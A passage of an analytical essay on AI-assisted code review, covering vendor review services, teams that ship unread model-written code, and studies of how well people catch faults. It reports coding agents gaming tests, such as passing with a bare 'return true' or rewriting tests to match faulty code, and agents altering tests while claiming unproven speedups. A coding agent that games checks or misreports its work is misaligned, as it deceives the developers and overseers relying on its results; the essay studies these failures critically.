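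These figures show that far more changes now get comments, but they don't measure the share of real faults that the service finds. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, where authors leave about half the comments without a code change, because the two companies count different things. Out of 1,000 comments, authors might act on 530, ignore 465 and mark five as wrong, which would fit both reports.

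When the service launched, the researcher Nir Zabari complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what each agent looks for or why the service was better than other tools (InfoQ, 2026). The documentation describes the steps but doesn't name the model that performs each one.

In the version of the plugin that besthub.dev describes, Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, summarises the change. Five agents running the more capable Sonnet review it. Haiku then scores each finding from 0 to 100, and the plugin posts only those that score at least 80. A similar command on skills.sh gives Haiku no task harder than listing the relevant guidance files, and has Sonnet write the summary. Developers evidently disagree about whether a small model should summarise changes.

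*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), which Osmani co-wrote, gives newer figures. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. A second agent reviews each diff in a fresh context before the pull request is created. After that, some agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert (undo after merging) fell by more than 40%.

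This is better evidence than a count of comments, because it concerns what happened to the code after it merged. Still, the total number of reverts may have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have had 20% more reverts. The figure also leaves out some faults, which the team fixes with a further change instead of a revert. And since the comparison is between two periods, better writers may account for part of the improvement.

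Every reviewer in this process is Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) searched personal logs for changes that Claude had passed and a different model had then reviewed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of the 51 changes. That is worrying for anyone who relies on Claude alone, but it doesn't show how much using a different model helped, because another run of Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

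### Cloudflare's mixture of models

Cloudflare is more open than the other two companies about dividing the work between expensive and cheap models. It built its reviewer for its own engineers, but the reviewer runs partly on computing services it sells, so Cloudflare's account is also an advertisement for them.

Up to seven specialist agents review a code change. Those looking at code quality, security and performance used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex, which Cloudflare describes as fast and relatively cheap. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, handled text-heavy jobs such as reviewing documentation. Cloudflare reserved the strongest models it used, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the coordinator, which removes duplicates and false alarms, rates the severity of each problem and writes the report. The coordinator also reads the source code to check uncertain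 findings.

The plugin that besthub.dev describes does almost the reverse, with the smaller model scoring what the larger ones found. Cloudflare's choice seems sounder to the extent that a person relies on the report. Another specialist may catch a fault that a weak one misses, but no later step restores a finding that the coordinator wrongly discards.

Condensing the findings is also expensive. The top-tier models accounted for about 52% of the total cost, even though a review needs only one coordinator, so condensing cost about as much as all the searching. This counts against the idea that a team can save money by giving the summary to the smallest model.

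Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes, most of them more than once. A review cost $1.19 on average, and the median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. Anthropic's service costs more than twelve times as much, but that is the price customers pay. Cloudflare reports its own running costs, and it counts Kimi as free because the model runs on Cloudflare's machines.

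The specialists and coordinator produced about 1.2 findings per review, a number Cloudflare deliberately kept low. Cloudflare calls the accuracy impressive but publishes only the number of findings, not how many were correct. It also says the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own table the code quality reviewer's proportion is nearly 9% (6,460 of 74,898).

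Cloudflare spends less on reviewing small changes. For changes of up to ten lines, one general reviewer reads the code and a cheaper model coordinates, at an average cost of 20 cents. A change of up to 100 lines usually gets four agents, at 67 cents. Longer changes, and any that touch files that look security-sensitive, get the full set of specialists, at $1.68. Line count is a poor guide to risk, though. The one-line change that would have broken authentication at Anthropic would get a full review under Cloudflare's rule only if the name of its file or folder suggested security.

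Cloudflare doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review. The agents often lack information about why engineers chose a particular design. They can flag a change to an interface, but they can't confirm that every program using it has been updated. They also have difficulty detecting faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order.

Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* gives newer figures, which count breaches of the company's written standards. The reviewer had flagged close to 230,000 breaches and withheld approval in almost 16,000 cases. A breach isn't necessarily a bug, so these figures don't measure how many bugs the system finds. For rules that can be checked mechanically, Cloudflare has started to use conventional programs, which give an answer in milliseconds without a model.

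### Who approves the change

Under the original proposal, the checker advises and a person decides. Anthropic followed this in March 2026, when it said its service wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". The service also doesn't block them unless a team adds its own rule.

Cloudflare gives its reviewer more power. The system approves clean changes and blocks those with critical findings, but a single warning doesn't block a change. Engineers can override a block by commenting "break glass", and did so on 0.6% of changes in the first month. The low rate may mean that the blocks were usually justified, but a system that leans towards approval also gives engineers few blocks to override.

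Anthropic has since gone further by letting some changes merge without human approval. In the process Wang describes, a classifier estimates the risk of each change, and that estimate determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though some parts of the code always require a person. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* offers customers a similar arrangement, in which a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve them. A change that needs no human approval can merge before anyone has read the condensed report.

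## The view that people can stop reading code

Some developers now ship code without reading the diff or a report on it. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, expects this to become common. He says many programmers who used to insist on writing their own code now let a model write it but insist on reviewing the result. He thinks they will also stop insisting on review.

Martin reviewed code by hand for years and now has a rule against reading any of it. He says outright that this isn't safe, but he accepts the risk in exchange for the speed he gets from generated code.

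### Why review might follow writing into automation

Human review never guaranteed bug-free code, so teams always had to decide how many rounds were worth the time. Martin argues that another round now uses only tokens, and that a model doesn't tire. Bugs that reach users also matter less than they did, because the tool that wrote them can fix them.

Instead of reading generated code, Martin uses automated rules that block common faults in it, such as duplication and bogus tests. He also recommends using different models as reviewers. One sees only the diff, another the whole repository, and a third only the specification. The model that wrote the code then fixes the problems they find and they review it again, with no involvement from him.

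So models still check the code, but their findings go back to the model that wrote it, and no person needs to see them. Martin judges the running program. For a service that reports American football scores, he would ask whether the scores match the games, whether answers arrive within 200 milliseconds and whether any credentials appear in the logs. His agents turn these questions into tests, which he doesn't read line by line either. Then he tries the program himself, as a customer would.

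Some evidence supports his claim about repairs. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and 5,044 human ones from the same open-source projects. The same agent wrote 69.6% of the later fixes to agents' changes. But the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones. The study also omits bugs that nobody has noticed, which an agent can't repair until someone or something finds them.

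### A security-related parser that its developer rarely reviews

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a project, ShellSyntaxTree, whose code he rarely reviews. This seems reasonable, even though a mistake could be serious. He also develops Netclaw, an AI assistant with thousands of active installations. Netclaw asks its user before running a command unless the command fits a pattern the user has already approved, such as `git pull`. ShellSyntaxTree, a separate program, works out the pattern from the text of the command. If it gets one wrong, Netclaw may run something the user never approved.

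He gives three reasons why this works. The first is that the program has a narrow job. It reports how a command is put together and doesn't guarantee that the command is safe. When a command depends on something the program can't access, such as an outside variable, the program warns that it can't analyse the command.

Checking is also fast. Stannard collected thousands of commands that models had issued in Netclaw and generated similar ones for PowerShell, Microsoft's command language. The program can run through thousands of cases in under a minute, so he reruns the whole collection after every change to the parser.

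Finally, he gets feedback quickly. He tries early versions in his own copy of Netclaw and adds any fault he finds to the collection. He does see new failures, which usually take him a day or two to work through.

If the parser is too strict, Netclaw asks an unnecessary question and the user notices. If it is too lenient, Netclaw runs a command it should have asked about, and someone has to go looking for the mistake. Stannard says he looks for both kinds of mistake.

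He also applies the argument narrowly. He thinks people should read most code that models write, and that applications holding user data and secrets are much harder to check with reasonable effort.

### StrongDM's software factory

The software company StrongDM applies the idea to security software, a harder case. McCarthy, its co-founder and technology chief, started the company's AI team with two colleagues in July 2025. People don't write the team's code, and its rules, given in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, saw a demonstration in October 2025 and was struck that the software managed users' permissions, since security software is the last thing he would expect a team to build from unreviewed code.

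The team got little working until it added tests, and then its agents began to cheat. For example, if a test checks only that an administrator can open a file, a function containing just `return true` passes, even though it would let everyone else open the file too. An agent can also rewrite a test in the codebase to match faulty code.

StrongDM therefore uses *scenarios*, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team to test a product. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing. This repetition could weaken the secrecy, because if the agent writing the code gets the details of each failure before trying again, it gradually learns what the scenarios contain.

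Many of these programs include a language model, so their behaviour varies from run to run. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, and often needs a model to judge the runs. This measure counts all failures equally. If 990 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, satisfaction is 99%, whether the other ten loaded slowly or showed the payroll to a former employee.

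The scenarios run against copies of other companies' services, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* explains that the team builds each copy from the service's published interface and from unusual behaviour it has observed, then compares the copy with the real service until it stops finding differences. Agents can then run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service. Coding agents also built the copies, so a copy may contain errors where an agent misunderstood the real service.

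McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer has room for improvement. Willison calculates that as $20,000 a month and says the approach interests him far less at that price. McCarthy's account shows that a small team can build software this way, but it does not show how reliable the software is, because it does not include a count of faults that reached customers.

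Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that it is hard to trace a failure to a responsible person when no human reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copy of the service. Even if the company is accountable, its engineers would have to investigate a failure in a program none of them had read.

### One change, from specification to rollback

Suppose a company sells a program that controls access to shared files. The company wants the program to remove people's access when they leave their jobs, and nobody will read the code.

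A person first writes a specification saying that an employee must lose access to all company files within one minute of their account closing. An agent writes the code. Another system then uses a simulated file service to run tests that the agent can't see. The company releases the new version to a few customers first, while monitoring software counts errors and slow responses. If something goes wrong, the company rolls back to the previous version.

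| Stage | What it would catch or stop | What it would miss or leave |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Colleagues disagree about whether contractors count as employees | Nobody thinks of links that open a file without a login |
| Hidden tests | The code removes the employee's own access but not access through a team | The same fault, if no test uses a team |
| Simulated service | The code reads only the first page of a long list of files | The same fault, if the copy returns the whole list at once |
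| Staged release | The program crashes on account names from an old system | A fault that affects none of the first customers |
| Monitoring | Errors increase after the release | A former employee can still open files, which causes no error |
| Rollback | A crash that began with the new version | Files that a former employee has already copied |

A mistake in the specification can get through every later stage. If a specification for file sharing omits links that work without a login, tests based on it will probably omit them too. Someone reading the code might notice that it handles only two of the three ways to share a file, but could miss this when tired.

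Staged release catches common faults well but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000 and the company starts with 200 customers chosen at random, the chance that none of them has the problem is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The company will usually see no problem and release the fault to everyone.

Monitoring tends to miss faults that don't disturb anyone. A customer locked out of a file will complain, but a former employee who can still open one has no reason to report it. The company could add a nightly search for files opened from closed accounts, but someone would have to think of this fault first.

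Rollback is the weakest replacement for review once the harm is done. It can stop a leak, but it can't retrieve passwords or documents that someone has copied. It may not repair the company's own data either. If the new version deleted the wrong permissions, returning to the old version won't restore them without a backup. Martin's argument that bugs now matter less holds for a wrong score, which an agent can correct in minutes, but not for leaked credentials.

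### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Project maintainers often reject code that passes their tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared whether AI-written code passes tests with whether maintainers would accept it. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), published in August, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human authors' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time.

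METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, most had problems with documentation or formatting, and one didn't implement the task correctly. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take 26 minutes on average. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks themselves, so the agent's work was still useful.

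The second comparison, which METR (2026) published in March, was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

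METR treated that 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers wouldn't have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

This counts against relying on tests alone, but less than it first appears. Some of the rejections were for code quality, such as long-winded code or a breach of the project's conventions. Someone who never reads the code can ignore some of these problems, but agents will have to change the code later and may also do worse when it is messy. In the 2025 study, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that such standards matter less for AI. Other rejections were for faults in behaviour that the tests had missed, where the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

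METR's agents also got only one attempt, with no feedback, and the newest model used was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since surpassed. The tests were ordinary project tests, and a team that depended on tests alone would presumably write more.

Newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers built the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains for the previous version, the benchmark combines hidden tests with the maintainers' own criteria, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

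The 45.5% score is an average over weighted criteria, not the share of changes that were fit to merge. But the criteria do cover the kind of fault that a narrow test misses. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part. If an agent fixes only the part described, a test based on the request will still pass.

### When the writer also writes the tests

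An agent's tests can share its misreading of a task, and they can also leave a claimed improvement unproven. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make a program faster and had also altered its tests. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that the tests didn't cover.

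Hiding the tests, as StrongDM does, prevents the writer from fitting its code to them, but it doesn't help if the tests and the code rest on the same misunderstanding. Martin accepts that even reviewers from different models can all agree on the wrong thing when the specification is wrong, so he writes the requirements himself. He also says he hasn't fully worked out how to keep them accurate at the speed his agents work.

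### Comparison with the reviews people actually do

People who have stopped reading code can fairly reply that critics compare their tests with an ideal reviewer. Martin remembers some human reviews that were excellent at catching bugs, but says most were about style preferences and other developers' egos.

Several of the same studies support him. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted, so approval depends partly on who reviews a change. Qi and colleagues describe a performance fix to the scheduling program Cal.com that reportedly cut a calculation from six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers handled it, and one merged it after 1.1 hours, but nobody reported rerunning the measurement. Cognition audited the human solutions behind its benchmark and often found that they mishandled unusual cases. An agent also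 found a security vulnerability in one solution.

These results show that human approval is an unreliable guarantee, but reading code may still help, because a team can do it alongside hidden tests, simulated services and monitoring. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many faults reach users from teams that read their code and teams that don't, when both have equally good tests. Neither Martin nor StrongDM offers such a comparison, and records of real projects that merge code without review can only partly replace it.

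### Where the case is strongest

The case for not reading code is strongest when someone can state the right result in advance and easily check it across most of the situations the program will handle. The tests should come from someone who understands the task, and the AI that writes the code should not have access to them. A formal proof can cover every input, rather than just a sample, if someone can state exactly what to prove. Failures should also be quick to notice and easy to undo.

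ShellSyntaxTree meets most of these conditions, except that a command Netclaw wrongly approves may do something irreversible. StrongDM's permissions software meets fewer of them. Its hidden scenarios and simulated services are more thorough than the tests most teams have, but a mistake about permissions can go unnoticed and permanently expose data.

A team can decide separately for each part of a program whether to read the code. In the file-sharing example, it could leave the code that lays out a monthly usage report unread, because a customer would see a misplaced column and an agent could fix it the same day. It would have much less reason to leave the code that decides who can open a file unread. Osmani (2026) similarly says in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that the hardest job is now knowing which checks to build and how much to delegate.

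## Can people find the faults in long AI-written changes?

Depierre asked for studies of how well people find faults in model-written code. Three experiments from 2026 partly address this. Only one measured whether people could tell correct work from faulty work. The other two looked mainly at how people react when they believe a model wrote the code.

### Judging a single assertion

The experiment on correctness used assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition and stop the program if it is false. Some researchers suggest that people could review assertions about what a function must do, which are shorter than the function itself. This works only if people can recognise a wrong assertion. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers,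 could do so.

Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an English description and a model-written assertion. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it accurately. The functions came from a set of 26, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, and each participant saw a balanced mix of the two kinds.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 when they accepted one. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experienced programmers did better, and a model-written explanation didn't help overall.

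Treated as a reviewer, the average participant caught 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Suppose this person checks 100 assertions, of which 20 are wrong. They reject about 10 of the wrong ones and 21 of the correct ones, so two-thirds of their objections are mistaken. They accept the other 69, of which 10 are wrong. After more than three hours of reading, the share of wrong assertions has fallen only from 20% to about 15%.

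The results varied a lot between functions. Kaufman and Murali picked out the three functions with the largest gaps between the two kinds of assertion and the two with the smallest:

| Function | Recognised the incorrect assertion | Recognised the correct assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10.0% | 92.3% |
| `has_close_elements` | 17.6% | 76.9% |
| `choose_num` | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| `any_int` | 75.0% | 82.4% |
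| `match_parens` | 82.4% | 18.2% |

Each percentage of this kind in the experiment comes from only about 14 answers, so the exact values mean little. Still, people weren't simply inclined to accept everything, since most of them rejected the correct assertion for `match_parens`.

The function `common` returns the values that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion builds a comparison list by keeping each value in the first list that is also in the second and appears exactly once in the function's output. This keeps repeats from the first list, although the "exactly once" condition seems to rule them out. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion keeps both copies of 1 and wrongly requires `[1, 1]`.

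Trying one list with a repeated value would have exposed the mistake. In a follow-up, ten other programmers talked through their reasoning on these five functions. They judged the assertion wrong in 29 cases. In 18 of those they worked through a failing example, but in 14 of the 18 they already suspected a problem. People seem to look for a counterexample mostly after they notice something odd, and nothing about the Django guard looks odd.

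The study has two limitations. First, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Current models make fewer such mistakes, though those they make may be no easier to see. Second, Kaufman and Murali designed the experiment to test explanations. The gap between correct and incorrect assertions surprised them, and they analysed it afterwards, so someone should repeat the experiment mainly to test for that gap.

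### The effect of a label

People may review model-written code differently because the code is different, or because they know where it came from. Researchers can isolate the second effect by showing everyone the same code and varying only what they say about its origin.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. The participants worked at 20 software organisations and had seven years of experience on average. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. They varied which passages had the label from one participant to another.

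Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added 5 seconds on a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line passage. However, the distance their eyes jumped between resting points hardly changed. Short jumps usually go with close, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time but did not read more thoroughly, although many participants said they did.

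The extra time may not come entirely from suspicion. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, some by checking the code against it. The files also contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped participants find faults.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) tested people's preferences using false labels for who wrote each patch. The study had 125 participants, and the researchers analysed answers from 79 Master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, participants chose between a patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing that models had written both. The researchers then falsely told them that a person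 had written one patch and a model the other, and let them choose again.

Participants switched away from their first choice in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%) when the false label credited it to a model, and in 12 of 186 (6.5%) when the label credited it to a person. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but 28 cases are too few to rule out a moderate bias among them.

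Both patches in each pair had passed the relevant tests and the researchers' own inspection, so the experiment measured which of two acceptable patches people preferred, not whether they could catch a faulty one. Participants also answered eight simple questions about the patches, such as the name of a newly added method. The researchers threw out 26 responses because the person had got at least five wrong, which is a discouraging sign about attention given that the patches changed only 18 to 83 lines. However, none of the professionals failed, and some students may have made little effort.

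Earlier experiments on authorship labels had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. In another, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, varying the label and the complexity of the code. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

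Singh and colleagues' result suggests that teams should worry more about what the code is like than about whether reviewers know its origin. Labels are still useful for keeping records, especially since people can't reliably recognise machine-written code without help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this finding to a laboratory study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues. But a label that adds a few seconds of reading is unlikely to help reviewers find a fault that is hard to see.

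### Distant lines and missing lines

A long change is harder to review partly because lines that are far apart can depend on each other. Suppose line 100 of a change makes a function return times in UTC instead of local time, and line 1,700 compares one of those times with local midnight. Both lines look fine alone. At Depierre's limit of 400 lines an hour, the reader reaches the second line four hours after the first and has to remember a detail that seemed unimportant. Searching for every use of the function would help, but the reader has to realise that the change on line 100 makes a search necessary.

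The number of possible connections between functions also grows faster than the number of lines. Ten functions form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. In most pairs the two functions are unrelated, and a good reader skips nearly all of the pairs. A reader who doesn't know the code well has more trouble deciding which to skip.

Missing behaviour is a different problem because the diff has no faulty line for the reader to notice. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a model-written assertion for `has_close_elements`, a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion checks that such a pair exists whenever the function returns true. It checks nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returned false would pass.

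People can sometimes find omissions, though. The incorrect assertion for `any_int` leaves out the requirement that all inputs be integers, and three-quarters of participants recognised it as wrong. In the follow-up, programmers compared the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time, and several immediately noticed that the integer requirement was missing. They had a short list of requirements and a single statement to compare it with.

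Missing code is hard to notice in a long change, even if the requirements are clear. A reader can spot a wrong line just by coming across it and understanding it. But to establish that a 2,000-line change never checks the user's permissions, the reader has to go through all 2,000 lines and any existing functions that might do the check. Readers are therefore likely to assume that the check is somewhere they haven't looked.

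Despite the complaints, it is unclear whether coding agents produce longer changes than people do. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that model-written code is wordier, but that studies disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones, even when they use the same dataset. The answer depends on which agents and projects the researchers include.

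Larger changes take more of the reviewers' effort. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, analysed 33,707 pull requests by coding agents and counted the reviews and comments on each. The count correlated with size at about 0.6. Size alone also predicted which later pull requests would be in the fifth with the most reviews and comments, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when Dao and colleagues tested the prediction on projects outside its training data, the score dropped to 0.65. Much of the apparent effect of size therefore came from other differences. The count is also an imperfect measure of effort, because it includes what bots wrote and because a reviewer who gives up on a huge diff may write very little.

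### The "200 to 400 lines" rule

Many teams follow a rule that nobody should review more than 200 to 400 lines at once. The numbers come from a study of a team at Cisco Systems, which Jason Cohen published in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). It covered about 2,500 reviews by some 50 developers over ten months. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines as the amount of code in a review increased, and Cohen advised staying under 200 lines and never going above 400. His company, Smart Bear, sold the review software that the team used.

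Defect density can't show how many defects the reviewers missed. Suppose they find 4 defects in a 200-line change and 8 in an 800-line change, so the density falls from 20 per thousand lines to 10. It would fall that much if the longer change contained 16 defects and tired reviewers overlooked half of them. It would also fall that much if the longer change contained only 8, because much of it was renamed or copied code, and the reviewers found every one.

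The rule also treats all lines as equally hard to check, but a hundred lines of settings can be easier than ten lines that decide who may open a file. In Khojah and colleagues' study, the label had little effect on a simple five-line conversion function that resembled its neighbours, and more effect on a six-line passage with nested conditions.

Still, the advice is sensible, and older practice supports it. Fagan limited the speed and length of inspection meetings, which works out to about 300 lines in a sitting, but a team could inspect a large program over many days. The Cisco numbers are useful in a similar way, as a reminder that people tire and rush, but they don't mark a point at which review stops working. Cohen also obtained them from human-written code at a single company, long before anyone reviewed the output of coding agents.

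### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They asked each person matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes:

| Answer | For human-written changes | For AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
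| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves anyway and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These answers describe careful reviewers who know that plausible code can be wrong. When asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve, they most often mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as business rules or undocumented constraints. About 27% of those who found approval harder complained about the size of the changes.

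They understandably prefer their own reasoning, because the agent may have written the tests too. But Kaufman and Murali's participants were also reasoning for themselves, and they accepted half of the incorrect assertions and felt as sure of those answers as of their correct ones. A reviewer who approves a change because they have thought through the critical cases may have the same false confidence, and they can consider only the cases that occur to them.

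More encouragingly, the respondents said they gave higher priority to running code when a model had written it, and 65.0% said they would run or inspect tests to check difficult logic in AI-written code, compared with 52.1% for human-written code. A reviewer who runs the code may find faults that they would miss by reading it.

The survey can't show whether people behave as they say. It also always asked about human-written changes first, with the matching question about AI on the same page, which may have encouraged contrasting answers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents were willing to review AI-written work if it had a limited scope and a person who would answer for it. That survey apparently used the same 239 people, so it isn't independent support.

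### What happens on GitHub

Records of real reviews show what people do, but they are hard to interpret. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. It found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code.

This result is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, involved a person reviewing an agent's code. Most of the others began with an AI reviewer or concerned human-written code. Zhong and colleagues also judged who wrote the code by the account that submitted it, so they counted a change as human-written if a developer generated it with a model and submitted it under their own name. The true difference between the two kinds of code could therefore be larger or smaller than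 11.8%.

The extra rounds might occur because reviewers find more faults, ask more questions about code they understand less well, or repeat requests that the agent misunderstood. Conversations that began with a person reviewing human-written code led to related changes more often than the other kinds did, so more discussion of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean more repairs. The study also includes only code that somebody commented on. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a widely used dataset received no review.

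*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human review comments per thousand lines have been falling in the projects of 224 organisations that develop AI software, and presents this as a sign that people are paying less attention. That may well be true, but the measure has the same weakness as Cohen's. If a reviewer writes three comments on a 100-line change and three on a 300-line change, the rate falls by two-thirds, even though the reviewer might have read every line of both.

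The same paper found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors suitably. Accounts that submit pull requests in bulk had much lower review rates, sometimes below 30%. A few prolific accounts may therefore explain more of the missing review than a general reluctance to read AI-written code.

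### The LeadDev survey

LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, ran the survey that Kerner reports. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Of the 377 people who took part, 325 finished the survey. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies conclude that their people can't keep up with AI-written code.

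Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A reviewer who understands only the intent would probably approve the Django guard, because its intent was right.

Two-thirds of respondents also said that pull requests had grown, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. 38% thought AI tools had slowed their review cycles, while 25% thought the tools had sped them up.

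The 26% figure measures confidence, which poorly predicted accuracy in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. A doubtful reviewer might read more carefully and find more faults than a confident one. Few of the respondents' companies could check whether this happens, because only 22% track the defects that get past review.

In the survey, 47% of organisations had agents review their own code, which fits what researchers see in public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) covers 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, a reviewer came from the same product as the author. Many of the surveyed organisations evidently combine self-review with human reading, since the figures for the two, 47% and 82%, add up to more than 100%.

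### From one function to thousands of lines

None of the three experiments used a change of even a few hundred lines or measured the effect of length by putting the same faults in a short change and a long one. The 49% from Kaufman and Murali's study comes from assertions for single functions, so a team can't use it to estimate how many faults its own reviewers miss.

Real reviewers have some advantages over the participants. They often know the codebase, and they can run the program and ask the author what a line is for. Many programmers seldom write dense logical assertions, so they may be better at reading ordinary code. A fault in ordinary code may also affect several lines, which gives the reader more than one chance to notice it.

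However, the participants' task was in most respects much easier than reviewing a real change. They had a clear description of what each function should do, knew exactly which statement to judge, and could see everything relevant on one screen. Half of the assertions were wrong, so they had good reason to be suspicious. In a real change, most lines are fine, and a reader may go through hundreds without finding a fault. Kaufman and Murali limited the task to ten functions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after ten. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, a 3,000-line change would take 20 hours of meetings.

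These difficulties probably outweigh the advantages when a change is long. The reviewer has to make hundreds of small judgements like the ones in the experiment, and also work out how the parts fit together and what is missing. People did so badly with one statement at a time that they would probably do badly here too, unless running the code made up for it. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same faults in changes of 100 and 3,000 lines, giving reviewers as much time as they have at work, and counting the faults they find with and without running the code.

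The existing evidence shows that a competent person's review is not enough to establish that a change is safe. Unaided reading catches some faults, and people are fairly good at noticing a missing requirement when they compare a short list with a short piece of code. But for a change of several thousand lines, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the code is correct, and the reviewer's confidence adds little to it.

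## How many faults do model checkers catch, and does size matter?

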